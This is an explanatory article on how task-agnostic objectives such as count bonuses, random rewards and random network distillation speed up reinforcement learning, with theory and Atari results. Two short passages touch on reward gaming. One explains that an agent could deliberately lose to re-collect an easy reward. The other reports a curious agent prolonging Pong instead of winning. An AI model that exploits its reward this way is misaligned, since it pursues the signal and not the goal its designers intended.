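# Why objectives with no task information can still accelerate reinforcement learning

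## Reinforcement learning, exploration and what "no task information" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number set by a designer, and it might depend on points scored in a video game, distance covered by a simulated robot, or whether a language model's final answer is correct. Agents often learn a task faster when they also train on something unrelated to it, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places, or even random numbers. This seems odd, because a signal chosen without knowledge of the task can hardly point towards the solution. However, many signals that appear to contain no information about the task do contain a little.

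### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, a change called a transition, and the agent receives a reward. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces every learning problem to three signals: actions, states and rewards. The state must contain everything about the past that bears on the future, so that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The environment's dynamics are the rule for its transitions. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state.

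In a corridor of 20 states, an agent starts in the first state and can take two actions. "Right" moves it one state forward, and "left" sends it back to the start. Taking "right" in the twentieth state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other step gives 0, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. The best policy is to always take "right", which is obvious from this description, but the agent isn't given the description.

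The agent tries to maximise its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the twentieth step adds 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, to the return. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets 1 − γ as the probability at each step, here one in a hundred, that the agent permanently enters a state with no reward.

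A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a certain policy. For the policy "always right", the value is 1 in the twentieth state, 0.99 in the nineteenth, and so on back to 0.83 at the start. Each value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Most algorithms learn an estimate of these values and use it to improve the policy. The effect of a reward spreads backwards through the estimates for the states that lead to it, but only after the agent has received that reward at least once.

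### Why sparse rewards are hard

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) distinguishes dense rewards, which arrive after almost every action, from sparse ones, which arrive only after a long sequence of particular actions. Its example of a sparse reward is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross rooms and find objects before scoring. The corridor has the same difficulty without the game's other complications.

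Suppose the agent picks its actions by flipping a coin. It needs 20 "rights" in a row to collect the reward, and the chance of that is one in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. On average it will take about 21 million steps to reach the first success. Until then every reward it receives is zero, so nothing in its experience favours "right" over "left", and a better learning rule would not help.

Now suppose the agent records every action it has tried in every state and always heads for the nearest untried action. With 20 states and two actions, it has only 40 state-action pairs to test. Even if it tries "left" first in every state, it collects the reward by its fifteenth episode.

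In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) analysed a problem similar to the corridor. The agent moves through a grid N cells wide, sinking one row per step, and must steer right every time to reach a chest. The chest holds either treasure or a bomb, and each move right carries a small penalty. An agent that mixes random moves with the ones it thinks best needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes, about a quadrillion for N = 50. Short-sighted curiosity, where an agent experiments only when the very next observation will be informative, does no better. Such an agent soon learns what both actions do at the start, sees no immediate gain in taking the penalty for going right, and is unlikely ever to reach the chest. Deep exploration, which means following one plan over many steps to reach distant states, succeeds in on the order of N episodes.

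Most of the experiments with task-agnostic objectives use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then makes several passes over it, raising the probability of actions that did better than the value function predicted and lowering it for those that did worse. A clipping rule stops the objective from rewarding changes that move an action's probability more than a set fraction (typically 20 per cent) from its level when the batch was collected, so the policy changes in small steps.

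Standard PPO has no mechanism for deep exploration. It explores by sampling actions from its own policy, which is nearly random early in training. In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) ran PPO without any task reward in a 50 by 50 grid divided by walls into four rooms. After 2.5 million steps, the agent's visits still centred on the room where it had started.

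### A definition, and a test

The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, which the learning system computes itself. The agent then trains on the task reward plus the intrinsic reward multiplied by a weight β. Other remedies leave the reward unchanged and train the agent's network to predict something extra. Either kind is task-agnostic if the designer chose it without knowledge of the task reward, but "without knowledge" needs a more precise definition.

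Hold the dynamics fixed, and imagine many different task rewards that someone might attach to the same environment. An objective carries no task information if, given the dynamics, it is statistically independent of the task reward:

P(objective | dynamics, task reward) = P(objective | dynamics).

In practice, we can test this by moving the corridor's reward from the last state to the seventh and leaving everything else unchanged. If the designer would have added the same objective, at the same strength and with the same probability, the objective passes the test.

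"Objective" here means the rule, not the values it produces. A bonus for rarely visited states will have different values once the task reward has drawn the agent to one end of the corridor, but the rule for computing it stays the same. A rule that takes the task reward as an input uses task information.

An objective can satisfy the condition "given the dynamics" and still reflect a good deal of knowledge, such as the fact that a single door joins two halves of a building. If people who set tasks tend to put the reward behind the door, an objective that draws agents through it will help on many of those tasks without any information about the particular task.

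Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, secured independence through the order of events. Their agent first explores with no reward at all. Only afterwards does it receive N tasks, in the form of rewards attached to the transitions it has already collected. The exploration bonus in their algorithm, UCBZero, depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each state and on nothing it has earned. They proved that the algorithm finds near-optimal policies for all N tasks after a number of episodes of order

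log(N) · H⁵SA / ε²,

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the shortfall one is willing to accept. SA is the 40 of the corridor. The number of tasks enters only through its logarithm, since one well-spread set of data serves them all. For a single task the guarantee is as good, in its leading terms, as the one for the algorithm's counterpart that sees the reward from the beginning. These are worst-case bounds for environments small enough to list in a table, and they promise nothing about a game played from pixels. They do settle that an objective can pass the test and still produce the data that a task needs.

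### Three grades of ignorance

Candidates for the label differ in how much they respond to.

Grade one is white noise: a reward drawn afresh at every step, with no dependence on the state or the action. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, added noise from a bell curve centred on zero to the task reward and shrank it as training went on. They report faster learning for PPO and for a second standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, on simulated robot tasks with both sparse and dense rewards. Mahankali and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, had written that a reward which ignores the observation is mere noise and does not help exploration. The theory that Ma and colleagues offer does not quite close the gap. It shows that noisy training targets leave the network's average output unchanged after one update and increase its spread, and it then counts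 spread as exploration. In the corridor, spread is cheap and twenty consistent moves are not. Still, a lucky draw can linger in a value estimate for a while and tilt the policy the same way over many steps, so a gain is not absurd. Because the noise has no content, any gain has to come from how the learning algorithm reacts to it. (The average must be zero. Noise that averages +1 pays the agent for every extra step, which is another objective altogether.)

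Grade two is a random function of the state, which assigns each state an arbitrary number and keeps it for at least an episode. Because the numbers stay fixed, an agent can plan to collect them. If the largest number is in the eighteenth state, an agent that has learned to seek it makes 17 correct moves in a row. An agent choosing each move by coin flip would do this on average once in 131,072 attempts.

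Grade three covers general functions of experience, especially novelty. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) used the classic bonus of β/√n for a state visited n times. After a thousand episodes of coin-flipping in the corridor, the agent has been in the first state about 10,500 times and in the tenth about 12 times, so the bonus is now about thirty times larger in the tenth. The bonus increases to the right, where the reward lies, because the far states are harder to reach and so have fewer visits. Computing it requires no information about the reward's location.

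### Where knowledge of the task slips in

A reward of +1 for every step survived can rely on task information even though it never mentions the score. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that this reward is enough for a high score in some Atari games. One is Breakout, in which the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, so a longer episode means more bricks. The task information is in the end-of-episode signal, because the game's designers chose which failures stop play along with the scoring. The sign of the reward adds more task information. If the corridor has no step limit, the same +1 teaches the agent never to finish, since with γ = 0.99 wandering forever is worth 100 and walking straight to the end is worth about 19. A designer who picks +1 for Breakout and −1 for the corridor has therefore used knowledge of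 the task. Applying +1 everywhere passes the test only if episode endings count as part of the dynamics, which is a generous assumption for most games.

Burda and colleagues hid the end-of-episode signal from their agents so that it could not reveal task information. The agents' only reward was the error in their own predictions, and dying was an ordinary transition that returned them to the start of the game. They still avoided dying, because they could already predict the start of the game and so earned little reward there.

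Task information can also enter less visibly, through tuning. A novelty bonus may contain no task information while β does, if someone tried several values and kept the one with the best score. A choice among eight values conveys at most three bits, compared with the 20 bits needed to specify the route through the corridor. This small amount can still matter because β controls how much the agent explores, and heavy exploration lowers the score in an easy game. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) describe the standard practice as tuning on Montezuma's Revenge and then testing on other games. They used this procedure to evaluate several bonuses, including random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. RND and two count-based bonuses averaged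 close to 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far above a baseline that explores only by taking occasional random actions. On six other games considered hard to explore, the bonuses showed no visible advantage over that baseline.

Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and one of the count-based bonuses on five different games. Both still beat the baseline by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge, but gained little elsewhere. So the leak through β does not explain their success on that game. Task information may still have leaked through the choice of methods, since researchers had been aiming at this game for years and presumably kept the ideas that worked on it.

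Network architecture is the hardest case to judge, because a network can carry information even when its weights are random. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) showed that convolutional networks, the standard type for images, have a built-in bias towards natural images. When randomly initialized networks were each fitted to a single picture, they reproduced natural images much faster than scrambled pixels or noise. In enlarging small pictures fourfold, the method scored 29.90 decibels on a standard measure of fidelity, compared with 28.43 for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on a large collection of images. Its advantage over interpolation came entirely from the structure of the network and the one picture it was fitted to.

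The definition permits using the fact that the agent sees images, and that images have edges and smooth regions, because this is a fact about the environment and holds for any task reward. But a designer's choice of which differences between images should count can bring in task information. Tang and colleagues had to decide when to count two screens as the same state. With raw pixels, their agent scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and 2,897 on Solaris, another Atari game; with a hand-designed summary of the screen, it scored 238 and 1,201. They concluded that a good summary encodes "information relevant to solving the MDP", meaning the decision problem itself. Osband and colleagues similarly argue that count bonuses in general work well only when the notion of similarity behind the count suits the task.

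Sometimes it is easy to see how task information enters an objective. In their Atari experiments, Mahankali and colleagues computed random rewards from features of the agent's value network, which learns from the task reward, so strictly speaking the objective contains task information. They also tried features from a completely random network, which contain none, and performance was slightly worse.

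## The argument that such objectives cannot help, and where it fails

There is a short argument that training on a task-agnostic objective is a waste of time:

1. An objective that is independent of the task reward carries no information about which behaviour the task rewards.
2. Only information about which behaviour the task rewards can speed up learning.
3. Therefore, averaged over the tasks an agent might face, training on the objective cannot speed up learning.

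The first premise follows from the definition of independence. In the corridor of 20 states, adding a novelty bonus doesn't make the reward any more likely to be in the last state. The conclusion still allows an objective to help or hurt by luck in a single case. A random reward function with its largest value in the eighteenth state will help if the task reward is nearby and hurt if it is near the start, but the sceptic claims that such gains and losses cancel out. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

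### The no-free-lunch theorems

The best mathematical support for the sceptic comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They treated a search problem as a function f that gives each point in a finite set a value from another finite set. An algorithm picks a point, observes its value, and uses everything it has observed so far to pick the next point, never repeating one. They proved that for any two algorithms a and b, any number of picks m and any sequence of observed values d,

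Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible function f. Any score that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for every algorithm. If the goal is to find a high value, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values does no better on average than one that heads downhill, or one that picks at random.

Igel and Toussaint give a small example in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. There are 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points, and four of them have a single 1. Whatever order an algorithm checks the points in, it finds the 1 on its first pick for one of these four functions, on its second for another, and so on, for an average of 2.5 picks. Adapting to the results doesn't help, because finding a 0 at one point gives no information about which of the remaining points has the 1.

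The same counting applies to prediction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18. Suppose a learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit the data, 19¹⁵ have f(0) = 0 and just as many have f(0) = 9. Preferring 0, the guess that seems natural, therefore requires an inductive bias, an assumption about which functions are likely. The paper also shows that experience with earlier problems can't supply the first such bias, since the same count applies to sequences of problems. So we can't answer the sceptic just by pointing out that a novelty bonus worked on ten games, because that is evidence about an eleventh only if we assume that the games resemble each other.

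### Why one shared environment is different

The theorems' result depends on averaging over all functions with equal weight. Igel and Toussaint proved that it holds under other weightings if and only if two functions have the same probability whenever one rearranges the other's values among the points. Real problems rarely satisfy this condition. Even a limit on how sharply values can change between neighbouring points breaks it.

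Tasks that share an environment violate it too. Let the points be policies and the value of each policy be its return. A policy in the corridor chooses one of two actions in each of 20 states, so there are 2²⁰ policies (counting only those that don't randomise). Half of them take "left" in the first state and never leave it. These 524,288 policies behave identically, so they have the same return under every task reward. If we shuffle the returns across all policies so that two of these policies have different returns, we get a function that no task reward can produce. A learner that knows the dynamics can try one of these policies and skip the other 524,287.

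The theorems also count every pick equally, no matter how many steps an agent needs to reach it. Suppose the reward is for taking "right" in one of the 20 states, with each state equally likely. If the agent could test states directly, any order would take 10.5 tests on average. In the corridor, an agent that chooses actions by coin flip needs more than a million steps on average, because the one-in-twenty chance that the reward is in the last state alone adds about a million to the average. An agent that always heads for the nearest untried action needs at most 300 steps. Neither agent has any information about where the reward is, so the second premise is false.

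Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) considered this objection in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained agents without giving them any tasks. They answered that the dynamics shared across tasks provide the necessary inductive bias. They analysed tasks in which the agent must be in a certain goal state at the end of an episode. The agent follows one exploration policy until it happens to end an episode in the goal, and from then on it returns there. If the policy ends an episode in state s with probability ρ(s), finding a goal at s takes 1/ρ(s) episodes on average. The longest average search is therefore shortest when ρ is equal for all states. With 20 states, the search then takes 20 episodes on average, wherever the goal is.

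The formula also shows how much task information would help. If the agent knows how likely each goal is, it should visit each one in proportion to the square root of its probability. For two possible goals with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, the best policy visits them two-thirds and one-third of the time, and finds the goal in 1.8 episodes on average. Visiting them equally often, which doesn't require knowing the probabilities, takes 2 episodes on average.

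A sceptic could restore the symmetry by averaging over environments as well as rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that if rewards and transition probabilities are both drawn uniformly, all deterministic policies have equal weight on average. But this result describes the agent's position before it has taken a step. Once it acts, it learns about its particular environment, and what it learns applies to every task there. The sceptic would also have to defend the uniform average because, as *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out, any weighting of problems needs a justification.

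None of this proves that a particular objective helps. Wolpert (2020) warns in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed establishes nothing about which algorithm to use, because an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution. If the reward in the corridor were always in the first state, a bonus for reaching distant states would only slow the agent down.

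### What else a learner lacks

An untrained agent lacks more than information about the reward. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) lists what agents can transfer between tasks, including datasets, representations of observations, policies, value functions and models of the environment. A task-agnostic objective could help by supplying any of these.

The most obvious shortage is of data from distant states. An objective must produce deep exploration to supply that data. The objective needs no information about those states, because the agent collects the information when it reaches them.

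The agent also needs a model of the dynamics, whether it stores one explicitly or builds the same knowledge into its value estimates. In the corridor, actions always have the same result, so the agent needs to try each one only once in each position. Where results vary, the objective has to make the agent repeat each action often enough to estimate the probability of each result.

An agent that uses a neural network needs useful features, which are the quantities the network computes from its input before producing an output. As long as every reward is zero, the correct value of every screen is zero, and the network can predict this perfectly without using the screen. An extra training target that varies between screens, even a random one, trains the network to compute features that distinguish them. Such an objective could help without changing where the agent goes.

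Finally, the agent lacks a policy that is easy to adapt to a new task. PPO changes a policy in small steps, so it matters how far the starting policy is from a good one. An objective can help here if it leaves the agent with behaviours that many tasks need, or with knowledge that stays useful when the reward changes. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) does the latter by splitting value estimates into a part that depends on the dynamics and a part that depends on the reward, so a new task changes only the second part.

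An objective may help in one way and hurt in another. A bonus for unfamiliar states could produce excellent data but also a policy that never stays in one place, which is a bad starting point for a task that rewards standing still. Training on the bonus also takes steps that the agent could have used on the task.

### Reward-free exploration

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can get the data and dynamics model it needs without any reward. They split learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes and records states and actions without receiving any reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It is then given a reward function, possibly one designed to exploit gaps in its data, and must use its records to compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best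 possible. The same records must work for every reward function, however many there are. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for N tasks requires slightly more data as N grows.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of where this would be useful. An engineer may want one robot arm to learn dozens of tasks without exploring again for each one, and researchers may want to reanalyse a drug trial for outcomes nobody specified when it began.

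The main difficulty in the proof is that some states are almost impossible to reach, so no agent can collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues ignore these states. They call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, and they ignore the rest. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so over an episode of H steps, ignoring one state at one step lowers the expected return by at most H times the probability of reaching it then. They set δ = ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states. There are at most S × H combinations of state and step to ignore, so the total loss is at most SH × δ × H = ε/2.

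For each remaining state and each step, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, then runs a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there. On arrival, it picks an action at random so that it tries them all. The agent then collects data by repeatedly running a policy drawn at random from all those it has learned. Jin and colleagues prove that each action in each significant state appears in the data with at least 1/(2SAH) of the highest probability that any policy could achieve, where A is the number of actions. In the corridor, with S = H = 20 and A = 2, this fraction is 1/1,600.

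The agent then estimates the transition probabilities by counting. With enough data, the estimated model predicts the return of every policy under every reward function to within ε, so it covers all tasks before anyone has chosen one. Once the agent receives a reward function, it finds a nearly optimal policy in its model. That policy's return is at most 3ε below the optimum: ε from misestimating the optimal policy's return, ε from imperfect planning, and ε from misestimating the chosen policy's return.

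### The price of not knowing the task

Jin and colleagues showed that a number of episodes of order

H⁵S²A / ε²

is enough, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, and that no algorithm can manage with fewer than the order of H²S²A/ε². Later work closed the gap. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reduced H⁵ to H⁴ with an algorithm that directly shrinks the error in its value estimates for all policies and rewards, and another algorithm reached H³. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, then proved that H³S²A/ε² is also the minimum when transition probabilities can differ from one step of the episode to the next.

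An agent given its reward from the start needs only on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes in the same setting. Withholding the task therefore increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of S. The table omits the factor H³/ε², which is the same in both cases.

| Number of states (S) | One known reward (SA, with A = 2) | Any reward (S²A, with A = 2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 20 |
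| 200 | 400 | 80,000 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000,000 | 2,000 |

The extra factor arises because an agent that doesn't know the reward must estimate the probability of every possible next state for each action, rather than just the average value of what follows, since the reward could later be placed on any combination of states. Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses an environment in which each action leads to one of many end states with almost equal probabilities. A small error in one of these probabilities does no harm by itself, but the errors add up if the reward is placed on exactly the states whose probabilities the agent overestimated. Many copies of this problem are placed at the ends of a branching tree, so the agent must solve each one separately.

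An agent that started afresh for each of M known rewards would need about M times the episodes in the middle column, so exploring once for all rewards takes fewer episodes after roughly S tasks. Far fewer tasks are needed if the reward comes from a limited list. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm then needs only on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, the same as for a single known reward, provided the length of the list is at most polynomial in S, A and H. This match holds only when ε is small, because their bound also includes a lower-order term, H⁴S²A/ε. For an environment the size of the corridor, ε has to be below about 1/400, compared with about one in 500 million for the best earlier bound.

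Their exploration method is close to an ordinary novelty bonus. The agent receives an intrinsic reward of 1/(c + n) for an action it has tried n times in a given state at a given step, where c is a constant. The choice of objective matters a lot, even among objectives with no task information. Jin and colleagues calculated that an earlier method, which spreads the agent's visits over states as evenly as possible, would need a number of episodes proportional to S⁵.

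These are worst-case bounds, and they can be very loose. For the corridor with ε = 0.1, H³S²A/ε² is 640 million episodes, while systematic testing takes 15 and coin flipping takes about a million. The bound has to cover environments where actions have random results, which they don't in the corridor. The bound is still useful because it grows more slowly than the number of episodes coin flipping takes. In a corridor of 50 states with 50-step episodes, the bound is about 63 billion episodes, while coin flipping takes about a quadrillion, and the gap widens with every state added.

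The sceptical argument is partly right. If the agent has one task and can observe its reward from the beginning, the reward-free guarantee is never better than the best guarantee for an agent that uses the reward. But Jin and colleagues note that the algorithms with good guarantees deliberately encourage visits to new states, while nearly all those in practical use rely on simple randomisation. A task-agnostic objective adds little to a learner that already explores well, but it could greatly help PPO, which doesn't.

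### From tables to neural networks

All these bounds, like Zhang and colleagues', are for environments with few enough states to list in a table. An agent that plays a game from pixels must generalise from one screen to another, and theoretical results for such agents are sensitive to assumptions about how they generalise.

*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that when transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, the number of episodes needed grows with d² whether or not the agent knows the reward. However, *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) recounts a proof that under the slightly weaker assumption that only the optimal values are linear in the features, reward-free exploration can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the episode length H.

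*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) brings the theory closest to neural networks. It covers a broad class of kernel methods, which make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. One such measure, the neural tangent kernel, describes very wide networks under certain training conditions. Because the measure is fixed, the theory does not account for features that improve during training, and improving features is one way a task-agnostic objective might help.

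The theorem also assumes near-perfect optimisation. Jin and colleagues' agent finds a policy within ε of the best in its model, which standard planning methods can do when the model is a table. A neural network trained by gradient descent has no such guarantee, and can fail to find a good policy even when the data are sufficient. Most practical methods also don't separate the two phases, but train one policy on both rewards at once, so the objective keeps influencing behaviour after the agent has found the task reward.

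Early tests with neural networks fell well short of the theory. *URLB* (2021) gave agents up to two million steps without reward and then 100,000 steps to learn a task. No method reached the level of fully trained agents on most tasks, and some did worse than agents that started from random weights. Longer reward-free training didn't reliably improve the results. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) did better by training a model of the environment first, but its agents still needed the task-learning phase to collect information they had missed. Jin and colleagues had argued that finding the reward is not a serious obstacle, since good exploration visits every significant state often enough to reveal it. This held for the pixel-based agents on tasks with dense rewards, such as walking, but sparse rewards remained hard to find.

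## Novelty bonuses and random networks

The algorithms behind the reward-free guarantees count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. An agent that plays a game from pixels can't keep such a count, because it almost never sees the same screen twice. Novelty bonuses for neural networks mostly try to reproduce the effect of counting without storing a table of counts. One of the best known uses an untrained network to do this.

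### Counting visits

The classic count bonus for a state visited n times is β/√n, because the error in an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bonus therefore follows the agent's remaining uncertainty about what the state leads to. After four visits it is half what it was after one, and after a hundred it is a tenth. Fang, Tao and colleagues note in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) that in environments small enough to list in a table, bonuses of this form come close to the best possible balance between exploring and collecting known rewards.

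When states are images, changing a single pixel makes a new state, so almost every screen earns the full bonus and the agent has no reason to prefer one direction over another. Shrinking the images doesn't solve this. Ali Taïga and colleagues reduced each screen to 42 by 42 pixels and eight shades of grey for their count-based bonuses, but that still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible images.

A pseudo-count replaces the table with a density model, which gives each screen a probability ρ based on the screens seen so far. Training the model on the same screen once more raises the probability to ρ′. If the model were a real table with N visits out of T, then ρ would be N/T and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(T + 1). Solving for N gives

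N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If a screen made up 2 of the first 100, seeing it again raises its probability from 0.02 to about 0.0297, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of 2. The formula helps with screens the agent has never seen. If a new screen resembles old ones, the model might assign it a probability of 0.001 and raise that to 0.002 after seeing it once, for a pseudo-count of about 1. In 2016 an agent with this kind of bonus explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and scored up to 6,600 points. The method needs a good density model of the game's screens, which is hard to train.

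### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* in 2018, needs no density model. It works as follows:

1. Fill a network f, the target, with random weights and never change them. It turns any screen into a list of numbers.
2. Create a second network f̂, the predictor, with weights θ that can change.
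3. When the agent reaches a screen s, compute both outputs and pay the agent the squared distance between them, ‖f̂(s; θ) − f(s)‖².
4. Train the predictor on the screens the agent has collected, so that its error on them falls.

The bonus soon becomes small for screens like those the agent has already seen, but stays large for unfamiliar ones. The target's output is meaningless, which doesn't matter because the bonus depends only on whether the predictor has been trained on similar screens. Any fixed function of the screen would therefore work as a target. Even the constant zero can work, since an untrained predictor gets that wrong too.

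A random network has two advantages as a prediction target. Its output for a given screen is always the same, so the predictor's error can't come from chance. And if the predictor has the same architecture as the target, it can represent the target's output, so the error can't come from limited capacity. The remaining error comes mostly from too little training on similar screens, plus any difficulty gradient descent has in fitting the target.

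Some setting of the predictor's weights copies the target exactly on every screen, including those the agent has never seen. If training found it, the bonus would be zero everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training a predictor on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measuring its error on fresh images of that digit. The error fell steadily as the number of training examples rose, so gradient descent doesn't jump to the perfect copy. It would be just as bad if the predictor learned nothing about similar screens, because every screen would then count as new. Counting visits by exact pixels has this problem. RND therefore relies on networks generalising moderately, which no theorem guarantees.

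The full method also rescales the inputs, because a frozen network can't adapt to them, and divides the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its returns. It keeps two value functions. The one for the task reward counts rewards only until "game over", while the one for the bonus keeps counting into the next game, so an agent that dies loses only the time it takes to return to where it was. If the task rewards were also counted across games, an agent could collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose and repeat.

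### Montezuma's Revenge, then and now

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on the bonus alone, without the game score. The agents still consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. Four out of five runs in the best setting reached 6,700 points at some stage, above the average human score of 4,753. This is partly because a player needs keys to open doors, so an agent searching for new rooms picks up keys, which are worth points. The scores didn't stay high, because picking up the same key stops being new.

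They then added the task reward and compared three versions of PPO on six games with sparse rewards. Most runs used about two billion frames, roughly a year of continuous play at normal speed.

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with next-screen prediction error | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
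| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference on three games and little or none on the others. A larger experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, with 1,024 copies of the game in parallel, averaged about 10,000 points. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, reported that every run found 20 to 22 of the 24 rooms. One run of a smaller but longer experiment found all 24, passed the first level and scored 17,500. The bonus spiked the first time an agent picked up the torch. In that episode, the agent went through 17 rooms, collected gems, keys, a sword and an amulet, and opened two doors.

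PPO scored 2,497 points without any bonus, so the early rewards in this game aren't too sparse to find. Even random play finds the first key every few hundred thousand steps. Finishing the level is harder because it has six doors and only four single-use keys, and the last room lies behind two doors. The agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. The RND bonus for saving a key was too small to outweigh those points, and agents saved keys only rarely, by accident.

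These scores were records in 2018, but later systems have far surpassed them. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that by 2020 a system that used a meta-controller to manage learning across games had succeeded at 57 Atari games. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) reached an average of 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall!, a game in which RND had scored nothing. The best agent trained on an intrinsic reward in their comparison scored about 14,500 and 16,200 on the two games, respectively.

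Mhammedi and Cohan's method still uses RND's prediction error, but no agent learns to maximise it. Many copies of the game run side by side, each making crude random moves for up to 20 steps at a time. Copies that have lost a life then restart from the position of the surviving copy with the highest score, with ties broken by which screen has the largest RND error. Points are so rare in these games that the RND error usually determines which copy is chosen. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed it, the search failed. Once the search has found a high-scoring route, PPO learns to play it by starting near the end and working backwards.

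This suggests that much of RND's difficulty came from training a policy to pursue a bonus that fades as the policy reaches new screens. Random moves from the right starting point are more efficient. Later experiments with random rewards also found that RND's error is a poor measure of novelty and that agents don't maximise it well. But the comparison isn't quite fair to RND, because the newer method has to save and restore game positions, which a physical robot can't do. It also uses the score and the loss of lives to choose survivors, so only its tie-breaker is task-agnostic.

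Mhammedi and Cohan think a similar search would suit language models, since restoring a position means going back to an earlier piece of text. Existing methods already write several partial answers in parallel and copy the promising ones, usually using a trained model to grade them. An uncertainty signal like RND's could replace that model, but this is only a proposal.

### Playing without a score

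The curiosity study that Burda and colleagues published shortly before RND went furthest in removing the task. They trained PPO agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no score and no end-of-episode signal. The intrinsic reward was the error in predicting the next screen:

‖g(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²,

where g is a trained network, xₜ the current screen, aₜ the action and φ a function that turns a screen into features. Unlike RND, this asks what will happen next.

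"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared several choices of φ, the features in which prediction error is measured. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominate the error. Two kinds of features did well across the Atari games: the output of a random, frozen network, and features trained to reveal which action the agent had just taken. Agents with the trained features scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent. The trained features beat the random ones in 55 per cent of the games, which is close to even. An advantage of the random features is that the predictor's target never changes.

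Some agents did much more than beat random play, which is a low standard. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot began to walk. When one agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. OpenAI observed that, against the built-in opponent, the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could score worse than random ones.

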